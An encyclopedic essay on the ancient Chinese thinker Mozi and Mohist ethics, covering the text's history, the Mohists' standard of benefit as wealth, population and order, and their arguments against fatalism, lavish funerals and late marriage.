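# Mozi's consequentialism and its collective goods: wealth, population and order

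## Mozi, the book that bears his name, and consequentialism

Mozi, or Master Mo, whose personal name was Mo Di, was a Chinese thinker of the fifth century BCE. He founded Mohism, which rivalled the school of Confucius for about two hundred years. He and his followers, the Mohists, judged customs, policies and ways of acting by whether they benefit or harm the world, and by benefit they meant mainly wealth, a large population and social order. Many philosophers therefore call them the first consequentialists, meaning the first thinkers to hold that right and wrong depend on the value of outcomes.

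### Life and setting

Historians know very little about Mozi himself. In the *Shi Ji*, his Han dynasty history, Sima Qian devotes twenty-four characters to him, writing that he was an official of the state of Song and lived in the time of Confucius (who died in 479 BCE) or later. Modern scholars have proposed 468–376, 490–403 and 478–392 BCE for his birth and death. Knoblock and Riegel (2013) point out in *Mozi* that every attempt to date him this way gives him an improbably long life. They also find that the evidence for his birth in Lu, Confucius's home state, suggests only that he lived there for a time. Scholars usually compromise by saying that he was active around 430 BCE.

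Mozi probably came from the working population. His surname, Mo, means "ink", and some scholars have guessed that it began as a nickname for a dark-skinned labourer or a tattooed convict, though it may just have been a rare surname. The Mohist writings are better evidence, since they are full of carpentry, trade and economic hardship and have almost nothing on courtly ceremony. From this the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* conjectures that Mozi was an artisan, perhaps a carpenter. In one anecdote King Hui of Chu, a large southern state, pleads old age and will not see him. The official who receives Mozi instead likes his ideas but wonders whether a great king would adopt the ideas of "a humble man". Mozi answers that an emperor takes medicine even though it is only the root of a herb. The exchange is in Book 47 of the Mohist writings, which appears in the Chinese Text Project's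 online copy of W. P. Mei's 1929 translation under an older scroll number, as *Book 12*. Anecdotes of this kind date from several generations after Mozi's death, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* rates the case for a low social origin as suggestive but inconclusive.

Mozi lived at the start of the Warring States era, when China was divided into many states and the larger ones were absorbing the smaller. The era ended in 221 BCE, when the state of Qin conquered the rest. In Book 49, which appears in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 13*, the lord of Lu tells Mozi that he fears an attack from neighbouring Qi and asks whether there is any remedy. Campaigns could last a year, and in Book 20, the Chinese Text Project's *Economy of Expenditures I*, the Mohists complained that soldiers who escaped death in battle fell sick and died from irregular food and hard living. Meanwhile,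 noble houses spent lavishly. Visiting Wei, a small state between two powerful ones, Mozi counts hundreds of decorated carriages, hundreds of grain-fed horses and several hundred women in embroidered clothes in a single household, and reckons that the same money would maintain more than a thousand soldiers.

Mozi's followers formed disciplined groups under leaders called grand masters. Members paid contributions, and the groups trained them, found them government posts and sent some of them to defend cities under siege. The best-known story about Mozi is of a similar rescue. An engineer, Gongshu Ban, had built scaling ladders for Chu to use against the small state of Song. When Mozi heard of this, he set out from Qi and walked ten days and ten nights to the Chu capital, according to Book 50 (*Gong Shu* in the Chinese Text Project). He talked the king out of the war. On his way home, a gatekeeper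 in Song refused him shelter from the rain.

### The book

Nearly everything scholars know of Mohist thought comes from one collection, the *Mozi* (in italics the name means the book, otherwise the man). Its "books" are really chapters, each originally a bundle of bamboo strips that could circulate separately. According to Knoblock and Riegel, the Han bibliographer Liu Xiang (79–6 BCE) assembled them. Eighteen of the seventy-one chapters are lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Texts and Authorship* sorts the chapters into five groups of different origin.

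| Books | Contents | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Short essays on various subjects, including summaries of doctrine | Middle to late third century BCE |
| 8–39 | Essays on ten doctrines (8–37, the "core chapters") and two attacks on the Confucians | From the late fifth century BCE on |
| 40–45 | The "later Mohist texts" on logic, language, ethics, geometry, optics and mechanics | First half of the third century BCE |
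| 46–50 | Conversations and anecdotes, often called the dialogues | Middle to late fourth century BCE |
| 51–71 | Manuals for defending cities under siege | Uncertain, perhaps third century BCE |

A few of these dates rest on firm evidence. Book 18 mentions a war of 431 BCE, so its writer was working after that year. Book 19 lists Yue among the warlike states of the day, and since Chu conquered Yue in 334 BCE, the essay is probably a good deal older than that. Scholars infer most of the other dates from the language of the texts and from the opponents the writers seem to have in mind.

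Most of what follows about ethics comes from the core chapters. These originally contained three essays on each of ten doctrines, with the same title, known as the upper, middle and lower versions. Seven of the thirty are missing. In the nineteenth century the scholar Yu Yue proposed that the three versions came from three sects into which, according to another ancient book, the Mohists had split. The sinologist A. C. Graham later defended a modified form of the theory. The language of the essays is evidence against it. Their grammar and vocabulary do sort them into three groups, but the groups are of very unequal size, and in at least four cases the upper and middle essays on a doctrine fall into the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Significance and Chronology of the Triads* instead favours successive revision, in which the short upper essays came first and later writers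 expanded them, answered objections and sometimes changed the doctrine. When two versions disagree, the disagreement may therefore record a change of mind within the school.

Careful scholars write "the Mohists held" where older books have "Mozi thought". No part of the *Mozi* is presented as Mozi's own writing. Most of the core essays open with the formula "Our Master Mozi states", but Chinese writers of the period regularly attributed their own ideas to a revered teacher. Some essays argue at length in a narrator's voice and quote Mozi only now and then. According to *Some Observations on the Composition of the “Core Chapters” of the Mozi* (2015), some of the ten doctrines may not go back to Mozi's own teaching. The safest assumption is that Mozi set the themes and several generations of anonymous followers worked them out.

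The ten doctrines call on rulers to promote the worthy to office whatever their birth, and on everyone to "identify upward" by taking their standards of right from good superiors. They also call for inclusive care for all people, an end to wars of aggression, and moderation in both spending and burying the dead. The Mohists taught that people should follow the intent of Heaven, a sky or nature deity, and believe in ghosts who reward the good and punish the wicked. They condemned the courts' costly musical performances, and they condemned fatalism, the belief that destiny settles everything and effort is useless. Mohist advisers chose which doctrines to present according to the state's needs. In Book 49 Mozi tells a follower to begin with moderation in a poor state, and with inclusive care and the condemnation of aggression in a warlike one.

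### Custom and the search for a standard

The followers of Confucius, whom the Mohists called the Ru, guided their conduct by *li* 禮, the inherited code of ritual and good manners that set out how a son, a minister or a mourner should behave. The Mohists' own measure was *li* 利, benefit. The quarrel between the schools was largely between these two standards. The two words are unrelated in meaning and differ in character and tone, but they look identical in the Latin alphabet, so the English words "ritual" and "benefit" help to distinguish them.

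The Mohists argue against relying on custom in Book 25 (*Simplicity in Funerals III* on the Chinese Text Project). Their opponents defend expensive burials and three years of mourning by asking why the gentlemen of the central states would keep up these practices without ceasing if they were not the way of the sage-kings. Mozi replies that these people are only "deeming their habits convenient and their customs righteous". East of Yue, he says, there was once a people who cut up and ate each first-born son because they thought it good for his younger brothers. When a grandfather died, they carried the grandmother away and abandoned her because, they said, one cannot live with a ghost's wife. South of Chu, another people scraped the flesh from their dead parents, threw it away and buried the bones. The Yiqu, west of Qin, burned their dead parents and said that the dead rose with the smoke.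 In both places, a son who did this was considered a good son.

The Mohists compare lavish funerals with the eating of first-born sons among an eastern people. Rulers there had made the practice their policy, the common people had made it their custom, and they all kept it up without ceasing. Defenders of lavish funerals appeal to the same facts about their own practice, but if these facts do not make eating first-born sons right, they cannot make lavish funerals right either. It hardly matters whether the reports were accurate, since an imaginary custom would serve as well, so long as the listener agrees that it would be wrong. The Mohists take that agreement for granted, as they safely could with an audience of Chinese gentlemen, but the argument would not move a listener who thought that each people's customs were right for that people. It also leaves open whether any particular Chinese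 custom is bad, so the Mohists still had to show separately what was wrong with lavish funerals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this break between custom and morality as a strong reason to call Mozi rather than Confucius China's first philosopher. In a review of Chris Fraser's 2016 book *The Philosophy of the Mozi*, Harris agrees that the step was important but thinks it is debatable whether the Mohists were the first in China to take it.

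If custom cannot settle what is right, something else must. Appeals to authority did not help, because both sides in the dispute over funerals claimed to follow the same ancient kings. The Mohists instead took the tools of artisans as their model. In Book 4, they observe that artisans use a set square for squares, a compass for circles, a string for straight lines, a plumb line for verticals and a level for flat surfaces. Skilled workers can match these tools closely. Unskilled workers cannot, but they still do better with the tools than without them. The Mohists add that the men who govern states have nothing to measure by, and so show less discernment than a carpenter. The Chinese word for such a measure is *fa*, a standard, which covers tools, rules, definitions and people whom others can copy. To use a *fa* is to compare something with it, as a wheelwright holds his compass against a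 wheel to judge whether it is round.

Book 4 belongs to the latest group of texts, so it is poor evidence for Mozi's own words. But the comparison with the wheelwright's compass comes from Book 27, one of the core chapters, and the school seems to have shared the idea. Book 4 then asks who could serve as a standard for government. It rejects parents, teachers and rulers because there are many of each in the world and few are benevolent, and it settles on Heaven, whose care is impartial. Since the Mohists believed that Heaven wants people to benefit one another, they used the benefit of the world as their working measure of what is righteous.

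### Consequentialism and related theories

Consequentialism is a modern word for the view that right and wrong depend only on the value of outcomes. If a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch so that she can drive an injured neighbour to hospital, a consequentialist weighs the friend's disappointment and any loss of trust against the neighbour's treatment. The fact that she promised does not count separately. Someone who thinks that promises are binding in themselves may agree that she did right, but would say that she had to override a real obligation.

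Consequentialism alone does not specify which outcomes are good. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, values outcomes by the sum of individuals' well-being, with everyone's counting equally. If thirty neighbours would enjoy a street party and two would lose a night's sleep, a utilitarian subtracts the misery from the total enjoyment and compares the result with what would happen if they held the party elsewhere or not at all.

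Utilitarians then need an account of well-being, and they disagree about what it is. Hedonists hold that it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so piano lessons are good for a child only so far as they bring the child enjoyment, then or later. Other people's enjoyment of the playing is good for those people. On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If knowledge is on the list, a boy who hates learning to read, and never comes to enjoy books, is still better off for being able to read.

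The Mohists had none of this vocabulary. They were looking for a reliable standard for judging practices, whereas a modern philosopher might define right action and deduce particular duties from the definition. The case for calling them consequentialists is that they judged a practice by its effect on the world's benefit. That benefit consists of several goods, and at least two of them, a large population and social order, look more like features of a whole society than of any one person's life. This fits poorly with a theory that starts from individual well-being and adds it up.

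Interpreters disagree about whether the Mohists meant the benefit of a single state or of the whole world, and whether people's pleasures and preferences count toward it. They also disagree about whether the Mohists called for the greatest possible benefit or only some, and whether a practice is right because it benefits people or because Heaven wills it. The most troubling dispute is over whether the theory would allow sacrificing one person for the good of everyone else.

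## Wealth, population and order as the content of benefit

The Mohists say which outcomes are good only in passing, while arguing about music, funerals and war. The best-known statement of their test for actions comes at the start of Book 32, an attack on the concerts of the great houses. They hold that a benevolent person works to promote the benefit of the world and to remove what harms it, and makes this a standard for everyone. Chris Fraser's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mohism translates the test as "Does it benefit people? Then do it. Does it not benefit people? Then stop."

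The Mohists come closest to explaining what counts as benefit in Book 25, the essay on funerals (in Book 6 of the Chinese Text Project's edition). They start with a dutiful son, who tries to enrich his parents if they are poor, increase the family if it is small, and restore order if its members are in turmoil. He gives up only when his strength, means or knowledge runs out. A benevolent person plans for the world in the same way, trying to increase its wealth and population and bring it order.

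The Mohists then apply this standard to lavish funerals and long mourning. If these customs can make the poor richer, increase a small population, protect those in danger and turn disorder into order, they are benevolent and righteous, and a good son should observe them. If they cannot, the benevolent should abolish them. This test adds security to the three tasks the Mohists have just named, but security depends on the other three. Later in the essay they explain that large states leave some small states alone because the small ones have full stores, sound walls and harmony between rulers and subjects. A poor state cannot fill its stores, one with a small population has too few people to maintain its walls and moats, and a disordered one loses its battles.

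The Mohists did not expect anyone to dispute that wealth, population and order are good. At the opening of Book 35 (in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 9*), they observe that rulers everywhere want their states to be rich, populous and orderly but end up with the opposite. Since their audience already wanted these things, the Mohists could focus entirely on showing which policies produce them. They never had to explain why these things are good, so interpreters have had to work that out.

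### Wealth

"Wealth" could mean everything a state produces, or enough food, clothing and shelter for each person in it. A state with a huge harvest may still have hungry people if its ruler takes most of the grain.

In Book 20, the Mohists claim that a sage who governs a state can double its benefit without taking land from outside, by cutting useless expense. The harvest could stay the same while the quantity of useful things grows. The Mohists judge clothes by how warm they are in winter and how cool in summer, and a house by whether it keeps out the weather and thieves, so decoration adds nothing to the usefulness of either. By this standard, pearls contribute nothing to a state's wealth. If rulers gave up collecting pearls, jade, rare birds, dogs and horses, the state could have several times as many clothes, houses, weapons, boats and carts.

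In Book 21 the Mohists add an upper limit on consumption. They write that the sage-kings told carpenters, tanners, potters and smiths to make what the people needed and then stop. Food should satisfy hunger, strengthen the limbs and keep the eyes and ears sharp, and nobody should send to distant countries for delicacies. King Yao ruled everything from north to south, yet he ate from earthenware and did not have soup and meat at the same meal. Ferrymen did not decorate their boats even when a duke came to cross.

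Kim (2023), in *Austerity in Mohist Ethics*, concludes from passages like these that the Mohists wanted people to have enough of a few basic goods, and that they limited these to what people strictly need for survival. The first claim is convincing, but the second is a little too strict. In Book 32 (*Condemnation of Music I* in the Chinese Text Project), the Mohists approve of the heavy taxes with which the sage-kings built boats and carts, because the boats and carts let gentlemen rest their feet and labourers rest their shoulders and backs. People don't need such rest to survive, so Fraser's phrase, the minimum needed for basic comfort, fits better.

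An opponent in Book 48 suggests that a state which has reached this minimum should be free to enjoy itself. People should work when the state is poor, and perform ceremonies and music when it is wealthy. Mozi replies that the state is wealthy only because its people work, and will lose its wealth if they stop. Fraser thinks the poverty and war of the period explain why the Mohists kept their list of goods so short. Kim takes the exchange as evidence that they would have kept it short in good times too. Mozi does refuse to relax in a wealthy state, but his reason concerns only the upkeep of wealth, and it would not rule out a concert in a state that had labour to spare.

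The Mohists give no rule for dividing wealth and do not call for equal shares, but their complaints are nearly always about people who lack necessities. They object to concerts because rulers pay for them by taking away the people's means of food and clothing. If a state's harvest grew by a fifth and the ruler spent the whole increase on bells, the Mohists would see no gain. They do want some wealth held in common, and their list of officials' duties includes collecting revenue from passes, markets, forests and fisheries to fill the granaries and the treasury.

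### Population

The Mohists counted a large population as a basic good at a time when China had plenty of land and not enough people to farm it. In Book 18, part of the Chinese Text Project's *Book 5*, they point out that the great states already have thousands of empty towns they could occupy without a fight, and vast tracts they could farm without conquering anyone. "Land is abundant but people are few", so a ruler who sacrifices lives to capture another empty town loses people, whom he lacks, to gain land, which he already has in excess.

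In Book 20 the Mohists say that a state can easily multiply its clothes, houses and carts once its rulers give up their hobbies, and that only its population is hard to double. They wanted people to marry young so that more children would be born.

The Mohists' reasons for wanting more people are mostly practical. In Book 32 they contrast human beings, who must work to live, with animals, which have feathers and fur for clothing and find water and grass wherever they live. Where good land lies idle, another farming family can feed itself and perhaps help to fill the granary. It also provides more workers to repair the walls.

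The size of a population is also a rough measure of how many people are staying alive. In Book 20, the Mohists explain how the rulers of their day reduce their own populations. They first blame forced labour that exhausts people and taxes that leave them short, so that countless numbers die of hunger and cold, and then war and the diseases that come with it. A ruler who looked only at his treasury could overlook a famine for some time, since heavy taxes might keep it full, but he would notice the famine if he counted his people. Much of what the Mohists recommend about population is therefore a matter of not killing people or letting them die.

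### Order

The Chinese word for order, *zhi*, also means "to govern". "Stability", a common translation, is too weak, because a cruel regime can be stable but would not be orderly in the Mohists' sense. The core chapters don't define the word, so Fraser gathered the passages where the Mohists describe order and its opposite, *luan* (turmoil), and found at least four conditions in them.

One condition of order is that people at every level of society follow the same moral standards, and that good leaders reward and punish fairly by those standards. In the Mohist story of the time before government, people each had their own idea of what was righteous and condemned everybody else's, until even fathers and sons could not live together. Loy (2021), in *The Nature and Scope of Mohist Morality*, explains why the Mohists tie shared standards so closely to reward and punishment. If rulers and people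 judge differently, the rulers may reward a man whom his neighbours despise, or punish one whom they admire, and they cannot govern people in this condition. How much agreement the Mohists wanted, and how much freedom it would leave, is a separate difficulty.

Order also requires peace and security, which Fraser describes as the absence of crime, deceit, harassment, injury, conflict and military aggression. Loy notes that the essays on Heaven contrast the rule of might with the rule of righteousness. Might rules when large states attack small ones, the strong oppress the weak, the cunning deceive the simple and the eminent lord it over the humble. By this description, a society without violence may still be in turmoil if its members deceive or despise one another.

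Fraser's third condition is that people have the virtues that suit their places in society. Rulers must be benevolent and subjects loyal, fathers kind and sons filial, and brothers must treat each other with affection and respect. The Mohists almost entirely ignore the social roles of women. Fraser argues from this condition that family loyalty has a secure place in Mohist ethics, despite the doctrine of inclusive care for everyone. A kind father has to do more for his own children than for other people's. His kindness is part of order, and order is part of the benefit of the world, so that benefit requires him to favour them.

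Finally, members of an orderly community help one another. According to Book 11, before government existed, people kept useful knowledge to themselves, let surplus goods rot and did not use their spare strength to work for each other. The Mohists were especially concerned for people who had no relatives to rely on. *Focus on Consequences*, a textbook chapter on ethics, quotes their picture of a better society, in which old people without family have support for the rest of their lives and someone looks after the orphans.

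These conditions create a logical problem. The Mohists use benefit to find out which customs are righteous, but order is part of benefit, and order already includes righteous conduct, such as that of a filial son. A defender of lavish funerals could therefore claim that they are part of order because a filial son buries his father with jade and chariots. In Book 25 the Mohists avoid this problem by judging order by things both sides can observe, such as hatred and robbery, which a Confucian would also call disorder. They argue that lavish funerals and long mourning make people poor. A bad younger brother then asks his elder brother for help, gets nothing and hates him for it, and people with no food at home and no clothes to go out in take to robbery.

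The problem is harder to avoid in the essays on Heaven's intent, where Fraser finds a broader use of "order". There the Mohists identify order with righteousness and good government, and take good government to mean a hierarchy in which the noble and wise rule. If so, their preferred form of state is part of the good as well as a way of producing it. Fraser adds that this would at most justify having a state, not the all-embracing moral code the Mohists wanted the state to teach.

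### Goods that belong to a group

Fraser describes many of the Mohists' goods as "public or collective", in contrast with the individual happiness that classical utilitarians wanted to promote. Population is the plainest case, since it is a property of the state and no subject has a share of it. Peace is collective for a different reason. A road free of bandits is safe for everyone who uses it, and one traveller's safety does not reduce another's. The virtues of social roles belong to particular people, but they require relationships with others, since a man cannot be a kind father without a child.

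Wealth is at least partly an exception among Mozi's collective goods, because when one person eats a bowl of millet, nobody else can eat it. The Mohists recognize that some people have too little because others have too much. Only the common stores, such as the granaries, are collective in the way that peace is.

Fraser connects the collective character of these goods to a more basic difference between Mohist and Western political thought. Utilitarians and most social contract theorists start with the interests of individuals and derive the good of society from them. On his reading, the Mohists start with society. They ask what way of life is best for it as a whole and recognise a person's interests mainly through his or her role in it, as ruler or subject, parent or child.

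Although these goods are collective, the Mohists did not necessarily value them for their own sake. Clean air is collective, since nobody can own a share of it, but people want it because they need it to breathe. Someone could likewise agree that order and population belong to whole societies and still hold that they matter only because of what they do for the people in those societies.

### Ends or means

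Fraser holds that wealth, population and order are intrinsic goods, meaning that they are good in themselves and not merely because they lead to something else. He treats them as parts of human welfare, in the way that a friendship can be part of a good life even though the friends do not use it as a means to one.

His interpretation fits the way the Mohists argue. For nine of their ten doctrines, they trace the effects of a practice to wealth, population or order, and no further. They do not ask what order is good for, and they have no developed idea of individual happiness from which they could derive its value. They defend government in the same way, arguing that people need rulers because there would be no order without them, and they take for granted that everybody wants order.

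But the fact that the Mohists stop there is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people usually stop arguing once the listener has what he needs. A doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower his blood pressure does not normally add that this matters because it may prevent a stroke. Rulers already wanted wealth, a large population and order, so the Mohists could have regarded all three as means to better lives and still have written exactly as they did.

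The main evidence on the other side is a passage in Book 32 about the people's three hardships: the hungry cannot get food, the cold cannot get clothing, and the weary cannot get rest. The Mohists then ask whether striking great bells and playing zithers and pipes will provide the people with food and clothing, and they answer that it will not. Hunger, cold and exhaustion happen to individual people. A few lines earlier, the Mohists praise boats and carts for resting tired feet and backs, which relieves the third hardship. Similarly, their standard for clothing in Book 20 is whether it keeps somebody warm.

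The theory covers more than the three hardships. Immediately after discussing them, the Mohists ask whether music can bring order when large states attack small ones, the strong plunder the weak, and thieves and bandits are everywhere. If order were valuable only as a protection against hunger, cold and exhaustion, they would hardly need to ask about it separately. Fraser can reasonably take this as a sign that order is a good in its own right.

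One reply is that the evils in the second question also have individual victims, the weak whom the strong rob and the simple whom the clever cheat. Perhaps plunder and fraud belong with the hardships on a longer list of things that make people's lives go badly. This reading fits Loy's view of righteousness as a set of norms by which individuals and communities can live together in peace and benefit one another. *Focus on Consequences* has a simpler version, in which people work for the right social goods and then benefit individually.

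The Mohists also treat the three goods as means to further goods. In Book 25, poverty leads to hatred between brothers and then to theft, and a poor, thinly populated and disordered state is open to attack. Fraser's case therefore has little direct support, since the Mohists so often give a further reason for wanting each good. It could still be right, because a thing can be both useful and good in itself, as many people think health is.

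The evidence differs among the three goods. Wealth looks like a means to welfare, because the Mohists judge food, clothing and housing by what they do for the people who use them. Fraser could answer that by "wealth" they mean the condition of being fed, clothed and housed, which is part of welfare. That is a fair answer, but the condition belongs to individuals, so wealth would no longer be a good of the group. His case is strongest for order, because the Mohists count a son's devotion to his parents as part of order, and that devotion is hard to redescribe as relief from some hardship.

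### What an added person is worth

The Mohists do not mention population in their argument about music, so Book 32 does not help to decide whether they valued it as an end or as a means. The answer makes a practical difference. A valley might feed a hundred families comfortably and have empty land for ten more. If ten new families farmed that land, fed themselves and had nothing to do with their neighbours, the valley would be better if a large population is good in itself, but no better if people are valuable only for the work, defence and help they provide to those already there. A third possibility is to count the newcomers' lives as good for the newcomers themselves, though modern utilitarians disagree about how to do that.

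Suppose a valley is so full that each new child means a little less grain for everyone. Someone who values population for the sake of the existing families will not want it to grow further, while someone who values it for itself has to weigh the extra person against the lost food. The Mohists do not say how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

The Mohists' wording gives some support to each side. In Book 25 the benevolent person increases the people *if they are few*, just as he enriches the world if it is poor. This sounds like a remedy for a shortage and doesn't imply endless growth. The comparison with the dutiful son points the same way, because he enlarges the family for the sake of parents who are already alive. But in Book 20 the Mohists discuss doubling the population as if it were plainly a gain. In Book 21 they tell craftsmen to stop when the people have enough, but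 they set no such limit on the number of people.

Book 20 also lists ways in which rulers reduce the population, and the two views differ on some of them. The list includes the deaths of soldiers in sieges and open battle, and the long separation of men and women during a campaign, which prevents children from being born. A dead soldier and a child who was never conceived make the same difference to a ruler's count of his subjects, but only the soldier has suffered a loss, because the child never existed. The Mohists had no need to separate these cases, because a ruler who gave up the campaign would prevent both.

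## How the Mohists argue from benefit: funerals, marriage and war

The Mohists tried to persuade a ruler that a belief or custom was wrong by showing him that it made his people poorer, fewer or more disorderly. Their fullest arguments of this kind concern fatalism, lavish funerals, late marriage and aggressive war. All four depend on claims of fact, such as how mourners behave or how many people die in a siege, and the Mohists give figures for the last three. A reader can therefore check much of the reasoning without first deciding whether wealth, population and order are the right goals.

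### Fatalism and the three tests

In Books 35 to 37, the Mohists attack fatalists, who held that fate settles whether a man is rich or poor, how long he lives, and whether his state is populous and orderly. In the translation on the Chinese Text Project, the Mohists first argue that judging a doctrine without a fixed standard is like marking the directions of sunrise and sunset on a turning potter's wheel. They then propose three tests. A doctrine should have a basis in the deeds of the ancient sage-kings, agree with what ordinary people have seen and heard, and benefit the state and the people when a government puts it into practice.

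The list differs slightly across the three versions of the essay. In Book 36 the Mohists add the will of Heaven and the spirits to the deeds of the sage-kings. They also replace people's eyes and ears with the books of the early kings, though they still appeal to eyes and ears a few lines later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts four tests.

For the test of precedent, the Mohists use two changes of dynasty. The tyrant Jie left the world in chaos, and Tang, who overthrew him, restored order. King Wu later did the same after the tyrant Zhou. The times and the people were the same before and after, so the Mohists conclude that the ruler's conduct made the difference. This is a sensible way to look for a cause, but the fatalists believed that order and chaos are fated, and they could answer that Tang's rise was fated too. The Mohists also search the early kings' laws, penal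 codes and speeches to their armies. They find none in which a king tells people that reverence does no good and cruelty no harm, but this proves at most that the early kings were not fatalists.

The test of eyes and ears is even weaker. The Mohists argue that fate doesn't exist because nobody has ever seen it or heard its voice. But fatalists never claimed that fate has a voice, and the same test would rule out righteousness, which nobody has heard either. Fraser admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Mohist reasoning is sometimes simplistic, and this argument is a fair example.

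The Mohists make their main case against belief in fate with the test of results, which they apply in Book 37 to one occupation after another. Rulers hold court from early morning because they think diligence brings order and negligence brings chaos. Officials wear themselves out collecting revenue because they hope for honour. Farmers leave home at daybreak because they expect a good harvest, and women rise at dawn to spin and weave because they expect cloth and warmth. The Mohists argue that if these people came to believe in fate, they would all slacken, government would fall into chaos, and the world would run short of food and clothing.

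In Book 35 the Mohists add that reward and punishment would stop working if people believed in fate. A fatalist thinks destiny, not virtue, brings rewards, so he has no reason to earn one, and a fatalist soldier guarding a city has no reason to refuse to join a revolt. Fatalism therefore fails the tests of wealth and order. At the start of Book 35 the Mohists also blame it for small populations, but they never explain how it causes them.

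The argument depends on the factual claim that belief in fate makes people idle. This is plausible for some people and some tasks, since a man who thinks the date of his death is already fixed may well stop taking his medicine. But a farmer who believes fate has made him poor can still see that an unsown field yields nothing, and he will probably go on sowing. The Mohists also provide a counterexample in Book 39, where they accuse the Confucians of teaching fatalism, yet have a hostile minister concede that Confucius was very learned and thought hard.

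Even if the premise is true, it supports only the conclusion that a government should not encourage fatalism. Fate could still exist, because a belief can be both harmful and true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the "doctrines" are mainly guides to conduct, so the test of results, like the test of precedent, is meant to establish whether a doctrine guides people well, not whether it describes the world correctly. This reading makes good sense of the argument about farmers and weavers, but it fits Book 36 less well, because there the Mohists conclude from what people have seen and heard, and from the deeds of the kings, that talk of fate is false.

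Loy (2005), in *On a Gedankenexperiment in the Mozi Core Chapters*, warns against forcing every Mohist argument into the three tests, since even the essays on fatalism contain several other kinds of argument. One of these concerns motive. The Mohists say that a lazy man who eats and drinks until his food runs out blames fate for his poverty instead of his own laziness, and that tyrants who lost their kingdoms made the same excuse. This casts suspicion on people who like fatalism, but their motives have no bearing on whether it is true.

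### Funerals

In Book 25 the Mohists put the test of results first, because both sides in the quarrel over funerals claimed the sage-kings' support. They first describe what the custom demands. A nobleman needs several nested coffins, a deep grave, many shrouds, rich embroidery and a massive mound. A common family can use up everything it owns on one funeral. When a feudal lord dies, his heirs empty the treasury to surround his body with gold, jade and pearls, and fill the grave with goods such as carts, horses, silk, bronze vessels, drums and weapons. Mourners also kill people to accompany the dead. In the Chinese Text Project's text, the numbers are several tens to several hundred for an emperor, and several to several tens for a general or minister.

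The living then mourn for three years after the death of a ruler, father, mother, wife or eldest son, and for one year after that of an uncle, a brother or another son. They mourn five months for other members of the clan, and several months for aunts, sisters, nephews and maternal uncles. A mourner lives in a hut and sleeps on straw with a lump of earth for a pillow. He eats too little and dresses too thinly, until his face is sunken and his hands and feet are weak. A gentleman of high rank has to be so frail that he needs help to stand and a stick to walk. A man who outlived all five people owed three years would spend fifteen years in mourning if none of the periods overlapped.

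The Mohists take the effect on wealth first. The custom buries what people have already made and stops them from making more. Rulers in mourning cannot come to court early, officials cannot open up new land or fill the granaries, farmers cannot work from dawn to dusk, artisans cannot build boats and carts, and women cannot spin and weave. Mei translates one phrase here as "Child-bearing is postponed", but the Chinese more probably refers to wealth that people have yet to produce. The Mohists write that seeking wealth this way is like forbidding people to plough and hoping for a harvest. By their own standard, the jade and pearls are a small loss, since jewels do not keep people warm. The greater losses are the carts, horses and silk, the labour that went into the mound, and above all the work that the mourners leave undone.

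Mourning reduces the population in two ways. Half-starved mourners in thin clothes cannot bear winter cold or summer heat, and countless numbers fall sick and die. Mourning also keeps husbands and wives apart, so they have fewer children. Oddly, the Mohists leave out of this calculation the attendants killed at the graveside, although there might be hundreds of them at a single emperor's funeral.

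The harm to order follows mostly from the harm to wealth. Officials in mourning do not govern and workers in mourning do not produce food and clothing, and the shortage leads to the family quarrels and robberies described earlier. A poor state also offers the spirits unclean grain and wine, a state with a small population has few worshippers, and a disordered state sacrifices at the wrong times. God and the spirits then ask whether it is better to have these people or not, decide that it makes no difference, and send down disasters.

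The Mohists then answer the defender who grants that the custom brings no benefit but insists that it was the way of the sage-kings. They describe three royal burials. Yao died on a journey to the northern tribes, and his people buried him in three shrouds and a softwood coffin, with no mound, so that oxen and horses walked over the grave. Shun died on a journey to the western tribes and lies beneath a marketplace. Yu, who died in the east, had a coffin three inches thick. These kings possessed the whole world, so they can't have chosen plain graves for lack of money.

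Mozi's own burial rules follow the same pattern. The coffin should be three inches thick (about seven centimetres in the measures of the time), and there should be three shrouds. The grave should be deep enough to hold in the smell but not so deep that it reaches water, and the mound just large enough for the family to find the grave again. Mourners may weep on the way there and back, and should then return to work and keep up the sacrifices. The Mohists call burial a benefit to the dead, as food and clothing are benefits to the living, and they think both need a limit.

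The cost of the buried goods is hard to dispute. The argument about mourning is weaker because it assumes that everyone from the ruler to the weaver keeps the strictest form of the code. A farming family that stopped work for three years would have starved, so most families probably kept a milder form that did less damage. Still, the Mohists need only show that plain funerals serve the three goods better than lavish ones, and the argument is strong enough for that.

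The Mohists' conclusion that lavish funerals are neither benevolent nor righteous also requires the premise that nothing outside the three goods counts. Confucians denied this. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, three years of mourning repay the three years of care that parents give an infant. The Mohists joke in Book 48 that the Confucians evidently know no better than an infant how to behave, but this does not explain why such a debt should not count.

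Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, defended a coffin that a follower thought too fine. In the Chinese–English edition of the *Mencius*, he replies that people of middle antiquity, from the sovereign down, had inner and outer coffins seven inches thick to satisfy the natural feelings of their hearts, not just for show. An ancient critic whose essay ends the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, objected to the Mohists' three-inch coffin. In James Legge's translation, *The Writings of Kwang-Tze*, he doubts that a man who would impose it on everyone can be said to love people.

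The Mohists could take such feelings into account as part of order, which includes a son's devotion to his parents. They would then have to show that a son can express this devotion just as well with a plain coffin. They begin such an argument by providing for weeping and continued sacrifices, which they describe as a way of being filial, but they do not develop it.

### The age of marriage

In Book 20 the Mohists try to show that a state can double even its population. According to the text on the Chinese Text Project, the sage-kings ordered every man to set up a household by twenty and every girl to marry by fifteen. Since then, people have married when they please, some men at twenty and others as late as forty. The Mohists average the early and late marriages and find that men now marry ten years later than the law required. If a couple has a child every three years, they say, two or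 three children could have been born in that time.

The midpoint of twenty and forty is thirty, which is ten years after the legal age. At one birth every three years, ten years gives three births with a year left over, so "two or three" is slightly cautious. It would be right if some couples had their first child in the third year of marriage and others not until the fifth. The Chinese sentence as it stands ends with the word for "years", but the context calls for a word for children, and Mei translates it as "children".

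But the average age of marriage is thirty only if early and late marriages are equally common. If three men in four married at twenty and the fourth at forty, the average would be twenty-five, and each couple would on average have only one or two fewer children than if all the men had married at twenty.

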